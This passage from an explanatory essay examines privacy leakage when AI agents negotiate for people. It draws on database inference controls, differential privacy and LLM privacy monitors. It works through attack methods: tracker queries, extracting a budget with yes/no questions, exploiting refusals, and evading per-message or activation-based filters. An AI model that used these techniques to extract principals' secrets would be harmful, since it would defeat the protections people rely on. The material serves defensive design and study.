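The café's three disclosures easily pass this test, but the budget is hard to test at all:

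| Parameter | What the delegate disclosed | The budget |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The delegate | Nobody |
| Recipient | The dealer | The dealer, by inference |
| Subject | The café | The café |
| Type of information | Opening date, other models, payment method | Spending limit |
| Transmission principle | Shared to arrange a purchase | None agreed |

The dealer now has a good estimate of the budget, although nobody sent it one. An analyst who checks each flow separately would approve all three without considering the budget.

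In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), Nissenbaum describes a chain in which people infer higher-order facts from lower-order data, and asks whether the norms for the data are enough to govern the facts. They are not enough in the café's case, because buyers routinely tell sellers when they need a delivery but rarely reveal their limits. Treating the inferred budget as a separate type of information lets an analyst ask whether the dealer ought to have it. But it doesn't identify who broke a norm, since the delegate sent only permitted facts and the dealer only reasoned from them.

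An analyst could hold the delegate responsible by treating each message as if it also contained whatever the recipient can work out from it. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) provides tools for this, because it expresses the theory in formal logic and includes rules for deriving one fact from others, such as a postcode from an address. These rules suit exact deductions, but the dealer has only narrowed the budget to a $500 range. Someone would have to decide how narrow the range must be before the delegate counts as having sent the budget, which is Kerr's problem again.

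The transmission principle offers a way around this. If the café gave its opening date only so that the dealer could schedule delivery, the dealer breaks that condition by using the date to set its price, regardless of how much it inferred. Solove calls such a change of purpose *secondary use* and treats it as a separate harm. But the argument works only if buyers and sellers recognise the condition. A hospital patient can reasonably expect a doctor to use their details only for treatment, but few people expect a seller to ignore what it has heard when it sets a price.

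The further questions in Nissenbaum's theory don't clearly settle the case either. The dealer gains what the café loses, and whether that is unfair may depend on whether the café could have done the same to the dealer. Markets are meant to help people make deals that benefit both sides. Dealers who exploit delivery dates could undermine that purpose, because buyers would learn to hide the dates and their machines would arrive late.

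### Norms, preferences and language models

Researchers who test language models often cite contextual integrity, but their tests use only part of it. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, reviewed nine such works. Seven described information flows using all five of the theory's parameters. Only one tested whether flows were appropriate, while the others looked for leaks of sensitive data, unnecessary sharing or breaches of regulations. All nine used laws, policies or people's stated preferences in place of social norms. None examined whether the norms themselves were legitimate or whether rewording a prompt would change a model's judgement.

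The objection about preferences also applies to the café, because "Keep the budget private" is one owner's instruction, not a norm that buyers and sellers share. A delegate that reveals the budget has failed its principal, but the disclosure isn't necessarily a privacy violation in Nissenbaum's sense. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu want researchers to stop claiming that tests based on preferences measure contextual integrity, though they do not dismiss the tests themselves.

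Their criticism concerns how researchers judge flows. Inference is a separate problem, because a researcher could fix everything on their list and still approve the café's three disclosures one by one. The PrivacyChecker prompt has this limitation because it makes a model judge each item it might send. The delegate would have to ask the same questions about the three facts as a set.

### Whether the dealer has done anything wrong

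In most of the cases that shaped these theories, people stood to lose more than money. The judges in *Maynard* worried that a month of tracking would show whether someone was a heavy drinker, an unfaithful husband or a medical outpatient. Such knowledge can humiliate people or make them afraid to live as they choose, so privacy theorists describe the harm in terms of dignity and autonomy. The café loses only money, so a refund would fully repair the damage.

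American law makes a similar distinction. In *FCC v. AT&T* (2011), the Supreme Court held that corporations have no "personal privacy" under the FOIA exemption that had protected the rap sheets. Businesses protect their secrets by other means, such as trade secret law and confidentiality agreements.

The distinction is less clear when the principal is a person. The tenant whose agent told the landlord about a suspended nursing licence could pay more rent, and would also lose control over who knows about a painful event.

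There is a good case that the dealer did nothing wrong. Both sides of a negotiation know that the other is trying to estimate their limit, and the café would estimate the dealer's cost if it could. A duty to ignore what a buyer says would also be nearly impossible to follow or enforce. The American Bar Association's conduct rules generally forbid lawyers from making false statements of material fact, but under the official commentary, claims about what settlement a client would accept ordinarily don't count as such statements. If negotiators may mislead each other about their limits, they have little reason to object when the other side guesses those limits well. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, reverse engineering and independent derivation are also not improper ways to learn a trade secret.

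This defence covers the inference but not every way of gathering the evidence. In *E. I. duPont deNemours v. Christopher* (1970), photographers flew over an unfinished chemical plant and took pictures that could have revealed a secret process. They broke no aviation rule, but a federal appeals court held that this was an improper way to learn the secret, because the company could not reasonably be expected to put a roof over a construction site. By similar reasoning, a dealer that poses as three enquirers or cites an invented regulation seems to wrong the café, as does a platform that searches buyers' private chats to help its sellers. The fault is the deception or the breach of confidence, so it remains even if the dealer's estimate of the budget is useless.

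None of this happened in the conversation about delivery, models and payment. The dealer asked ordinary questions and drew sensible conclusions, so the owner has no real complaint against it. The owner could still fairly blame the delegate, just as a client could blame a human buying agent who talked too freely to an honest seller. The delegate could have asked which payment methods the dealer accepted and mentioned the card only after they had agreed on a price.

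## What databases taught about answering many queries

The designers of *statistical databases* have to prevent in advance what courts judge after the fact, a set of small disclosures that together reveal too much. A statistical database holds confidential records about people, such as patients or employees, and gives out only counts, totals and averages for groups. Denning and Schlorer explain in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that these statistics contain "small vestiges" of the data behind them, and that someone who compares enough harmless-looking answers can work out one person's record.

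In *Data Security*, Denning and Denning distinguish *access controls* from *inference controls*. Access controls determine who may use a database and which data they may read. Inference controls limit what a permitted user can deduce from a carefully planned series of questions. An instruction never to state the café's budget works like an access control, and the dealer's questions about paperwork and delivery got around it.

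Researchers have worked on database inference controls since the 1970s. Unlike people who study conversation, they can often prove exactly what a series of answers reveals.

### Two permitted totals and one salary

Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker* (1979), use an imaginary university college with 12 people:

| Name | Sex | Department | Position | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | M | Computer science | Professor | $20,000 |
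| Baker | M | Mathematics | Professor | $15,000 |
| Cook | F | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 |
| Dodd | F | Computer science | Professor | $15,000 |
| Engel | M | Statistics | Professor | $18,000 |
| Flynn | F | Statistics | Professor | $22,000 |
| Grady | M | Computer science | Administrator | $10,000 |
| Hayes | M | Mathematics | Professor | $18,000 |
| Irons | F | Computer science | Student | $3,000 |
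| Jones | M | Statistics | Administrator | $20,000 |
| Knapp | F | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 |
| Lord | M | Computer science | Student | $3,000 |

Suppose a questioner cannot see this table but knows that Dodd is a female computer science professor. She is the only one, so the total salary for that group is her salary. The simplest defence is a *minimum query-set size*. If the database refuses queries that cover fewer than two people, it must also refuse queries that cover more than ten. Otherwise the questioner could take the total for everyone, $194,000, subtract the total for everyone except female computer science professors, $179,000, and get Dodd's salary, $15,000.

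The questioner gets around both limits with two permitted queries:

| Query | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 5 | $90,000 |
| Women who are not computer science professors | 4 | $75,000 |
| Difference | 1 | $15,000 |

The second group is a *tracker*, a permitted group that helps the questioner calculate a forbidden answer. Jan Schlorer, who devised the method, used only counts, so his questioner had to guess a salary and test it. Adding "or women who earn $25,000" to the second query leaves the count at four, which rules out that salary for Dodd. Adding "or women who earn $15,000" raises the count to five, which confirms that Dodd earns $15,000. Denning and colleagues call the first result a *negative compromise*, because the questioner learns only what the value is not. A dealer gets the same kind of result when a delegate truthfully says that $8,900 is too much.

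Schlorer's method needs a new tracker for each person. Denning and colleagues showed that a single group can usually expose everyone. With a minimum group size of two, any group of four to eight people works, such as the seven men. The database gives the total for men plus female computer science professors, $119,000, and for women plus female computer science professors, $90,000. Together these totals count everyone once and Dodd one extra time, so subtracting the whole payroll of $194,000 gives her salary, $15,000.

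Raising the minimum doesn't help much. If the database answers only queries that cover four to eight people, the questioner can ask for the mathematics department (four people, $83,000) and then for the mathematics department plus female computer science professors (five people, $98,000). The difference is again $15,000. Denning and colleagues describe a method that uses two helper groups and can work even when the minimum is a third of the database.

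Trackers are also easy to find. In a medical database, Schlorer found that ten or fewer characteristics were enough to single out 98 of 100 randomly chosen records. Someone who knew ten such facts about a patient could find a suitable tracker, if one existed, within 1,024 queries. Denning and colleagues concluded that very strict size limits would make a database useless for statistics without securing its records. The limits fail because they test each query alone, while the information about Dodd comes from subtracting one total from the other.

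### Limits on overlap

The two queries about women have four people in common. A database could refuse queries that overlap this much. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, studied a database that gives the total of any *k* records, as long as no two queries share more than *r* records.

Suppose each query must cover exactly three people and no two queries may share more than one. A questioner who wants Lord's salary can ask about the seven men as follows:

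| Query | Total salary |
|---|---|
| Adams, Baker, Engel | $53,000 |
| Grady, Hayes, Jones | $48,000 |
| Adams, Grady, Lord | $33,000 |
| Baker, Hayes, Lord | $36,000 |
| Engel, Jones, Lord | $41,000 |

The last three totals add up to $110,000 and count Lord three times and each of the other six men once. The first two add up to $101,000 and count only those six men, once each. The difference, $9,000, is three times Lord's salary. The same method works for any *k* in a large enough database. It takes 2*k* − 1 queries when no two queries may share more than one record.

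Limiting overlap slows the questioner down. Dobkin and colleagues proved that if each total covers *k* people and no two totals share more than *r*, someone who knows none of the values in advance needs at least 1 + (*k* − 1)/*r* queries to learn one exactly. With totals of 100 people and an overlap of at most one, that is 100 queries. A database that shut down after 99 would be safe from such a questioner, but also closed to every honest researcher. The limit would have to cover all users together, since they could pool their answers. Outside knowledge lowers the proven minimum, to 50 queries if the questioner already knows 50 of the values.

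A fixed list of permitted totals can be just as revealing. In another example from Dobkin and colleagues, the gifts of nine political donors are published only as 12 totals, each covering three donors grouped by industry, party, region or how much the administration favoured them. The sugar industry and the Northeast have two donors in common, so subtracting one total from the other gives the exact difference between the remaining two gifts. By combining the 12 totals in this way, a reader can calculate what every donor gave.

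### Auditing the history of answers

Dobkin and colleagues argued that the decision to answer a query must depend on what the user has already learned. *Query auditing* applies this idea through a program called the auditor, which keeps every past query and answer and checks whether a new answer, combined with them, would reveal a secret. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, distinguishes *offline* auditing, which looks for a breach after the database has answered, from *online* auditing, which must decide whether to allow each answer before the database gives it.

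An online auditor would have stopped the attack on Dodd. After giving the total for all women, it would have refused the total for women who are not computer science professors, because subtracting the second total from the first would reveal Dodd's salary. If the questions had come in the opposite order, it would have given the smaller total and refused the larger one.

When the secrets are ordinary numbers and the answers are totals, each answer is a linear equation. A computer can quickly check whether the equations fix any single unknown. Yes/no secrets are much harder to audit. Suppose a database records whether each of four cafés is in debt, and gives these three answers:

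- Among cafés A and B, one is in debt.
- Among cafés B and C, one is in debt.
- Among cafés A, C and D, one is in debt.

If the values could be any numbers, these equations would not determine any of them. But each café either is in debt or isn't. The first two answers show that A and C have the same status. They can't both be in debt, because the third answer allows only one, so neither is. B and D must therefore be the two in debt.

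With four cafés, anyone can check the possibilities by hand. Jon Kleinberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Prabhakar Raghavan proved that the general problem is *coNP-complete*. This means nobody knows a method that is fast in every large case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. An auditor can still be safe if it refuses whenever it can't finish the calculation, but users then lose some harmless answers.

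### Refusals that give the answer away

An auditor that calculates perfectly can still leak a secret through its refusals. Suppose a trade association holds the spending limits of three cafés, A, B and C, and reports the highest limit in any group. A supplier asks about all three and learns that the highest limit is $9,000, but not whose it is. The supplier then asks for the highest limit among A and B.

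If the true answer is $9,000 again, C's limit could be anything up to that amount, so a reply would reveal no exact value. If the true answer is lower, C must be the café with the $9,000 limit. An auditor that looks at the true answer first will therefore reply in the first case and refuse in the second. A supplier that knows this rule can infer from a refusal that C's limit is $9,000, which is the fact the auditor was trying to hide.

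*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposed that the auditor decide whether to refuse a query by using only that query and the past queries and answers, without looking at the secret data. The auditor considers every answer consistent with its past answers and refuses if any of them would reveal a secret. The questioner could do the same calculation and predict the refusal, so the questioner learns nothing from it. Here, an answer below $9,000 is possible and would expose C, so the auditor always refuses the supplier's second query.

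This approach leads to more refusals. If the three cafés are equally likely to have the highest limit, a true answer to the second query would have been harmless two thirds of the time. *Simulatable auditing* also covers partial disclosure. Under this stricter standard, the auditor checks how much a possible answer would change the probability that a secret lies in some small interval, and refuses if the change could be too large. This is closer to what a café needs, since a dealer can profit from knowing its budget to within $100.

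*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) describes an auditor that works out what each refusal reveals and accounts for that information in later checks.

*Controlled query evaluation* uses false answers as well as refusals. Joachim Biskup and Piero Bonatti studied a version that tells the truth if the truth is harmless, gives a false answer if only the false one is harmless, and refuses if both would point to a secret. Suppose a hospital wants to hide whether a patient has disease X or disease Y. If someone with no other information asks about X, the system says "no" whatever the truth is. If the questioner already knows that the patient has one of the two diseases, a "yes" would assert X and a "no" would imply Y, so the system refuses. It would refuse whichever disease the patient had, so the refusal doesn't reveal the diagnosis either.

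The system must remember its false answers in order to stay consistent, and honest users can't tell which answers to trust.

### How much noise is enough

A database can add random errors, or *noise*, to its answers instead of refusing to give them. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how large the errors must be. They considered a database that holds one yes/no secret for each of *n* people and reports roughly how many people in any chosen group have a "yes".

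Suppose a database holds a yes/no value for each of 1,000 people. For every possible group of these people, a questioner has an answer that is within 10 of the true number of "yes" values. The questioner looks for any table of 1,000 yes/no values whose counts are all within 10 of those answers. Some people may be a "yes" in the true table and a "no" in the questioner's. The true count for this group is its full size, and the count from the questioner's table is zero. The answer for the group is within 10 of both, so the group has at most 20 members. The same limit applies to the people with the opposite error, so the questioner's table is right for at least 960 of the 1,000 people.

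Nobody could collect an answer for every group, because 1,000 people form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. But Dinur and Nissim also found a fast attack that, for *n* people, needs only on the order of *n*(log *n*)² randomly chosen queries. It recovers nearly the whole table if the errors are much smaller than √*n*. For 10,000 people, √*n* is 100, or 1% of the total. They also showed that errors only somewhat larger than √*n* can protect the records from a questioner with limited computing time.

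*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* explains that the textbook by Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth states a general law that "overly accurate answers to too many questions" inevitably destroy privacy. To protect privacy, a designer can give accurate answers to a few questions or rough answers to many.

### Differential privacy and ten answers

The discovery of these attacks led to *differential privacy*, which Dwork, Nissim, Frank McSherry and Adam Smith introduced in 2006. It limits how much any one person's record can affect what a questioner sees. Suppose *D* and *D*′ are two databases that differ in one person's record, and *M* is the randomised procedure that produces the answers. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

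P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

The number ε (epsilon) is the *privacy loss*. If ε is 0, the output does not depend on anyone's record and is useless. If it is 0.1, changing one record can make any output at most e^0.1, or about 1.11, times as likely. To report a count with this guarantee, a database can add random noise from a *Laplace distribution*, a curve with a sharp peak at zero. The average error is 1/ε, so at ε = 0.1 the count is off by about 10 on average.

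The *composition rule* bounds the total loss from several answers about the same records. If one answer has a loss of ε₁ and the next a loss of ε₂, their combined loss is at most ε₁ + ε₂. By Bayes' rule, each answer can multiply the odds between two versions of a record by at most e^ε, and multiplying these factors adds their exponents. The rule still holds if the questioner chooses each query after seeing the previous answers.

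Suppose a questioner thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's record says "yes". The table shows how certain the questioner could become, at most:

| Loss per answer (ε) | After one answer | Total loss after ten | After ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1 | 73.1% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 10 | 99.995% |

Ten answers with a loss of 0.5 each make the guarantee nearly worthless, even though that loss may be modest for a single answer. A designer who wants to limit the total loss to 1 has to divide it among the answers in advance. A single count could then have an average error of 1, while ten counts would each need an average error of 10. An error of 10 hardly matters in a database of 10,000 patients, but it would make the counts meaningless in the college with 12 people.

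For long series of answers, a result called *advanced composition* gives a better bound on the total loss if the designer accepts a tiny chance that the guarantee fails. For 1,000 answers with a loss of 0.01 each, adding the losses gives a total of 10, while advanced composition gives about 1.8 with a one-in-a-million chance of failure. For ten answers with a loss of 0.1 each, addition gives the lower figure.

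### What carries over to a conversation

A negotiating agent can apply the main lesson directly by judging each answer together with the earlier ones. It can also apply the idea behind simulatable auditing by refusing questions according to a fixed rule that does not depend on the agent's limit.

A fixed rule works for questions but not for offers. If the dealer offers the machine for $8,300, the delegate can't decide whether to accept without looking at the secret.

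Differential privacy has the same difficulty. Someone querying a hospital database wants to know about thousands of patients, and noise that hides one of them barely changes the result. The dealer wants to know about one café, so the secret and the useful answer are nearly the same thing. The café's budget can be treated as a database with a single record. If the delegate answers the $8,300 offer with a privacy loss of 0.1 and treats acceptances and refusals symmetrically, the best it can do is accept 52.5% of the time when the café can afford the price and 47.5% of the time when it can't, which is too close to random for any owner to use.

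A more sensible one might accept 90% of the time when it can afford the price and 10% when it can't. One such answer can multiply the odds of one budget over another by nine, which is a privacy loss of about 2.2. After ten answers at different prices between the two budgets, the composition rule allows a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The dealer may learn much less than that, but a guarantee that loose no longer protects the café.

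Noise also does more harm in negotiation than in statistics. A hospital that reports 412 cases instead of 402 loses little. But a delegate that randomly refuses a good offer may lose the machine, and one that randomly accepts a bad offer wastes the owner's money. Even the milder noise that Rani added to offers led to fewer deals and higher prices for the buyer.

Another obstacle is that a conversation has no fixed set of queries. An auditor of salary totals can write each answer as an equation, because every query picks out a group and every answer is a number. In a negotiation, the dealer can ask about anything, and the delegate can reply in countless ways. No equation connects "three weeks would be too late" with a limit in dollars. Someone has to estimate how often buyers with different limits would say it, and a poor estimate can make a revealing answer look safe.

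An auditor also has to make assumptions about what the questioner already knows. The attack on Dodd began with her sex, department and position, none of which came from the database. The dealer likewise knows the rival sellers' prices and delivery times, so a remark about delivery became evidence about the café's outside option.

Differential privacy partly avoids this problem, because it limits what the answers add, whatever else the questioner knows. But it protects a person only from the consequences of having a record in the database. Suppose the trade association's differentially private statistics show that cafés opening within two weeks usually pay more than $8,000. The dealer can apply that pattern to a café that never gave the association any data, once the café's delegate mentions the opening date.

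## Why single-message checks fail and what tracking disclosures requires

Common privacy filters for language models don't take past disclosures into account, whereas a database auditor reviews its past answers before giving a new one. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *PLANTWIN* that tools for removing names and account numbers usually process each request without tracking what earlier ones disclosed. A filter that checks each outgoing message on its own is a *stateless check*.

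### One bit at a time

Suppose the café's owner installs an unusually good stateless check that measures exactly how much information a message carries about the café's limit and blocks any message that carries more than one bit. The dealer again starts by treating all limits from $5,000 to $10,000 as equally likely, then asks its six midpoint questions.

A yes-or-no reply carries at most one bit on average, whatever the question, so a check that looks at each message separately would pass any number of such replies. Here it passes the reply about $7,500 and the five that follow, which together give the dealer six bits and narrow the range to $78.

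The owner could have the check score the actual reply instead of the average. From the same starting point, the check would block a "yes" to $8,125, which carries 1.4 bits, but allow a "no", which carries 0.7 bits. A dealer that knows how the check works can therefore read a blocked reply as "yes". A blocked reply means "yes" at every price above $7,500 and "no" at every price below it, so the dealer learns exactly what it would have learned without the check.

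A lower threshold stops the search. If the check allows only half a bit on average, it blocks the delegate's reaction to any price between about $5,550 and $9,450. But that range includes every price at which the café and the dealer could trade, so the delegate could not bargain.

### What a stateless check misses

Messages that are harmless individually can be harmful together. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who extracts a password one character per turn, so that each output may look innocent. Disclosures can also reveal more together than they do separately, as they did when the café named the models it had considered and its payment card. The dealer can therefore learn more than it should even when every message stays within a set limit.

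Without the conversation history, a check can't correctly measure how much even a single message reveals. A "yes" to $8,000 reveals 1.3 bits at the start of the talks, but nothing once the delegate has said yes to $8,125. A check can infer little from "That's slightly over" without the price the dealer just named. It may therefore block a harmless repetition and allow the reply that completes the dealer's estimate.

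A text filter also misses information that an agent reveals through its behaviour. The buyer on a fixed concession schedule, for example, revealed its limit through the size of its bids. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) cites studies that recovered private information from the length and timing of a model's responses, and warns that content filters have difficulty detecting such behavioural leaks.

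Even a careful check of the final answer may miss secrets disclosed while the answer was being drafted. In *Answer-Only Disclosure*, Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that pair a small model on the user's device with a large one in the cloud. The small model reads the private document and drafts the next few words, and the large model accepts or replaces them. In their example, a user asks whether a $5,000 transfer is possible. The small model drafts a reply that mentions a balance of $12,480, the large model rejects the draft, and the user sees "It depends on your balance." The answer doesn't reveal the balance, but the cloud provider has already received it. When the researchers hid a six-digit code in a document, rejected drafts carried the whole code to the cloud in 5 of 48 sessions, though it never appeared in an answer.

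Finally, a check that refuses only when the conversation gets close to the secret shows where the secret is. Suppose the delegate declines to discuss any price within $300 of its true limit and answers truthfully otherwise. If the dealer asks about $8,125 and the delegate declines, the dealer knows the limit is between $7,825 and $8,425. The refusal gives the dealer 3.1 bits of information, more than twice as much as a plain "yes".

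### Why a longer memory is not enough

A model that sees the whole conversation, as many agents already do within a session, may still fail to work out the range of values that six answers leave possible. In the experiments by Patil and colleagues, seeing the earlier questions helped GPT-5 but not Qwen. In the hide-and-seek games, GPT-5.4 judged its opponent's beliefs poorly despite seeing every move.

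Models did much better at this kind of inference when they could run code, so a separate program should probably do the arithmetic. The language model is better at recognising that a remark about paperwork is evidence about money, so it would handle that part.

*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, found that combined leakage and inference across a session are the risks existing defences cover least. The only surveyed mechanism that addresses both is *information-flow control*, which labels sensitive data and follows the labels as a program uses the data. In a negotiation, every bid and refusal depends on the budget, so everything would soon carry the label. The café needs to know how much each bid or refusal reveals, which the label doesn't show.

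### Building a disclosure tracker

*Disclosure tracking* means keeping a running account of what a counterpart can infer from everything disclosed so far. The account begins with a list of the secrets and the facts that could help reveal them. The café's secrets are its limit, the opening date and the rival's quote. The related facts include who signs for purchases, how the café will pay, which models it considered and how soon it needs delivery. The tracker will miss any link between a fact and a secret that nobody has listed, but the owner can look for missing links by testing whether an inference adversary guesses the budget better when given a particular fact.

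The tracker then needs an estimate of what the dealer believes. The simplest estimate is the set of values that are still possible. *Very Static Enforcement of Dynamic Policies* (2015), a software security paper, describes an observer's knowledge as a set that always contains the true value and shrinks as the knowledge becomes more precise. A set is enough for truthful answers about prices, but hints that rule nothing out require probabilities, such as one for each $100 step between $5,000 and $10,000.

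After every message, bid, refusal or telling silence, the tracker updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, which requires estimating how often buyers with different limits would do the same thing. This estimate is the weakest part of the design, because nobody has good figures for how often a café with a limit of $8,400 calls $8,500 "slightly over". When in doubt, the tracker should assume that the remark reveals more. It may still underestimate what a dealer has learned if the dealer knows the market better than the tracker assumes.

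Before the delegate sends a draft, the tracker works out what the dealer would believe after reading it and compares that with a limit set by the owner. *Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (2017) precisely defines such a limit by specifying the observers, a statement, and a probability that their belief in the statement must stay below. The café's owner might require that the dealer's belief in "the limit is at least $8,000" stay below 60%. With the earlier figures for 100 buyers, the delegate could say that sooner would be better, which would raise this belief from 40% to 53%, but not that three weeks would be too late, which would raise it to 70%.

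That limit would also prevent the delegate from answering the first of the six price questions, since a "yes" to $7,500 raises the dealer's belief to 80%. An owner who wants some discussion of price needs a looser rule, such as never letting the dealer place the price limit in a range narrower than $1,000.

As in simulatable auditing, the tracker must refuse to answer whenever either possible answer would break the rule, so that a refusal doesn't depend on the secret. Suppose the dealer has narrowed the limit to between $7,500 and $8,750 and asks whether it is at least $7,700. A "yes" would leave a range of $1,050, which the rule allows, but a "no" would leave only $200, which it doesn't. The tracker therefore refuses to answer, regardless of the true limit.

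The record of disclosures has to persist across sessions for as long as the secret is worth protecting, and it has to cover every counterpart that might be the same party or share information. Keeping one record for all enquirers is safest, but a genuine second dealer may then get no answers about price because answers to the first already reached the disclosure limit. The limit should apply from the first message, since Ogundoyin and Ikram found that most first disclosures came early.

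The record itself needs protection. Kaneko and colleagues point out that an agent's accumulated record can leak through its dealings with outside services, or to someone who gains unauthorised access. A tracker can reduce the damage from a leak by storing what the agent has told each dealer but not the principal's true limit.

### The six questions again

With the $1,000 rule, the tracker handles the dealer's questions as follows:

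| Price the dealer asks about | Width of the range after "yes" or "no" | Reply | What the dealer knows afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7,500 | $2,500 either way | Yes | $7,500 to $10,000 |
| $8,750 | $1,250 either way | No | $7,500 to $8,750 |
| $8,125 | $625 either way | Declines | $7,500 to $8,750 |
| Any other price in that range | $625 or less for at least one answer | Declines | $7,500 to $8,750 |

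The dealer learns two bits instead of six. Given its $6,000 cost, its most profitable final offer is now $7,500, the highest price it knows the café can pay. After six answers it could have quoted $8,359, so the tracker saves the café $859. The café still pays $300 more than it would at the even split.

The same rule would have interrupted the conversation about paperwork. The delegate could have said that it needed no signature above $8,000, which would have left a range of $2,000. It could not then have called $8,900 too much, because that would have left only $900.

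This protection prevents some deals that would benefit both sides. If the rule covers reactions to offers as well as answers to questions, the delegate can't accept anything above $7,500. A dealer that had spent $7,600 on its machine would leave, although the two sides had $800 to share. If the dealer's cost is equally likely to be anything from $5,000 to $10,000, the café loses about a quarter of the deals it could have made. These deals offer the least gain, so they account for only 7% of the possible surplus.

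The owner can recover most of them by letting the delegate respond to only one binding offer. A dealer with a cost of $7,600 would then do best to ask for $8,175, and the café could accept. What the acceptance reveals can't raise the price of a sale that has already closed, though it may matter for the next one. But the delegate must be willing to walk away after a refusal, which may not be possible for a café that opens in 12 days. If the delegate keeps responding, the dealer can start at $8,700, come down by $100 at a time and sell for $8,400 at the fourth offer.

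### Existing systems that keep a running total

No system among those described here tracks a bargaining limit in this way, but some researchers have built parts of one for other purposes.

PlanTwin, a system by Yu and colleagues, protects a user's files from a cloud model that plans work on them. A program on the user's machine replaces each file with a short description made of fixed categories, such as "code file" and "authentication module". The program keeps a running total of what it has disclosed about each file. Disclosing the file's type adds 0.5 to the total, its role adds 2, and each link to another file adds 3. The program blocks any disclosure that would take the total over that file's budget.

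Across 60 test tasks, no password, key or other sensitive item reached the cloud planner, so a check for sensitive text would have found nothing wrong. But the descriptions could identify the files. Yu and colleagues had an adversary match a description to one of 15 candidate files, with no budget in force. The adversary succeeded 33.5% of the time from the type alone, 78.6% from the type and role, and 94.1% from all the categories tested, compared with 6.6% by guessing.

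Plan quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.801 with the normal budget to 0.639 with half of it and 0.513 with a quarter. When the running totals carried over across 58 tasks, the system used up its budgets and had to exclude eight files. Average quality barely changed, but on coding tasks, which used the same files repeatedly, it fell from 0.753 to 0.520. A budget that never refills would cause a similar problem for a café that buys from the same dealer every month.

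Yu and colleagues present their costs as a practical rule with no information-theoretic guarantee. The costs stay the same regardless of what the observer already knows. In the café example, such a rule would assign the same cost to a "yes" to $5,500, which reveals 0.15 bits, as to a "yes" to $7,500, which reveals one bit.

The method in *Answer-Only Disclosure* sends the cloud only the words that the user will see, which stops the leak through rejected drafts. A *leakage ledger* on the user's device records how far the private document shifted the probability of each piece of text from what it would have been with public information alone. Once the total for an answer reaches a set limit, the private document stops influencing that answer. Yuan and colleagues prove a bound on what the cloud provider can learn from the content of messages, but not from their timing. The bound holds even if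 the provider is malicious, regardless of what it believed beforehand.

The budget is in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. With a budget of 4 nats, the provider's chance of guessing a random six-digit code is at most 34%. The budgets of separate answers add up, so three such answers have a total budget of 12 nats.

A bargaining limit contains far less information than a six-digit code. If the café's limit is one of 50 equally likely values, $100 apart, it contains only 3.9 nats, so a ledger with a budget of 4 nats would let the delegate state it. A much smaller budget would protect the limit but might leave the delegate with little useful to say. On school mathematics problems whose numbers were hidden from the cloud model, an unlimited budget raised the smallest device model's accuracy from 41% to 83%, but budgets of 16 nats or less left accuracy close to what the cloud model achieved without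 them.

Chauhan and Revankar took a more approximate approach, using a trained model to estimate how many bits each reply reveals about a stored password or key. Their monitor edits replies when the running total reaches 90% of a budget and blocks them at 100%. In 50 artificial conversations, it caught gradual attacks that single-turn detectors missed. But the method estimates a lower bound on the information revealed, so the true total may exceed the budget while the estimate is still below it. Chauhan and Revankar describe the results as preliminary and don't claim that the monitor puts a hard limit on leakage.

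### Watching the questioner instead

NeuroFilter (Das and Fioretto, 2026) checks a conversation for signs that the other side is trying to get private information. As a language model processes a conversation, it computes many internal numbers called *activations*. NeuroFilter records these after each turn and calculates how they changed since the previous turn. Das and Fioretto trained a simple formula on labelled conversations to score how far each change points toward a privacy violation. The filter adds up the scores and stops the conversation when the total passes a threshold.

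In tests on the insurance scenario from the earlier audit by Das and colleagues, NeuroFilter caught every attacking conversation and flagged almost no harmless ones. Llama Guard, a general safety filter from Meta, missed 65% of the attacks and flagged every harmless conversation. A set of filters built from language models missed only 2.5% of the attacks, but it removed so much information that the agent could no longer complete any legitimate task.

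NeuroFilter's perfect score is based on at most 40 attacks. A filter that misses 7% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 40. The attacks also resembled those used in training. One model needed up to seven turns to detect all the attacks in other styles, but the dealer needs only six answers. Lowering the threshold to zero reduced this to five turns for two of the styles.

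A harder test used requests for harmful content split into innocent-looking questions. Accuracy passed 80% after three turns and peaked above 90% across six models. The requests covered subjects such as hate speech and criminal advice, so the result may not apply to private facts.

The filter needs access to the model's activations, which a café using a commercial service would not normally have. It also has to be trained for each setting, because the pattern that signalled a violation in the insurance scenario was almost unrelated to the one in the scheduling scenario.

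In bargaining, the larger problem is that NeuroFilter measures what the questioner seems to want, not what the delegate has revealed. Almost every dealer wants to know a buyer's limit, so a filter for that intention might flag them all. A dealer with no such aim can still learn the limit from a friendly talk about delivery. The score can also fall, because the changes between turns add up to the difference between the model's current state and its starting state. A long detour into harmless topics could in principle lower the total, even though the dealer would still remember everything it had heard.

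### Leakage along a chain of agents

Some firms divide a task among several agents, each of which passes its output to the next. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, asked how much the final output can reveal about all the agents' secrets if each agent's own output reveals only a little about its own. They assume that the secrets are independent and that each agent learns about earlier secrets only through the message it receives. If agent *i* reveals at most ε_*i* about its secret, they prove that the final output of *N* agents reveals at most

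2^(*N*−1) ε₁ + 2^(*N*−2) ε₂ + … + ε_*N*

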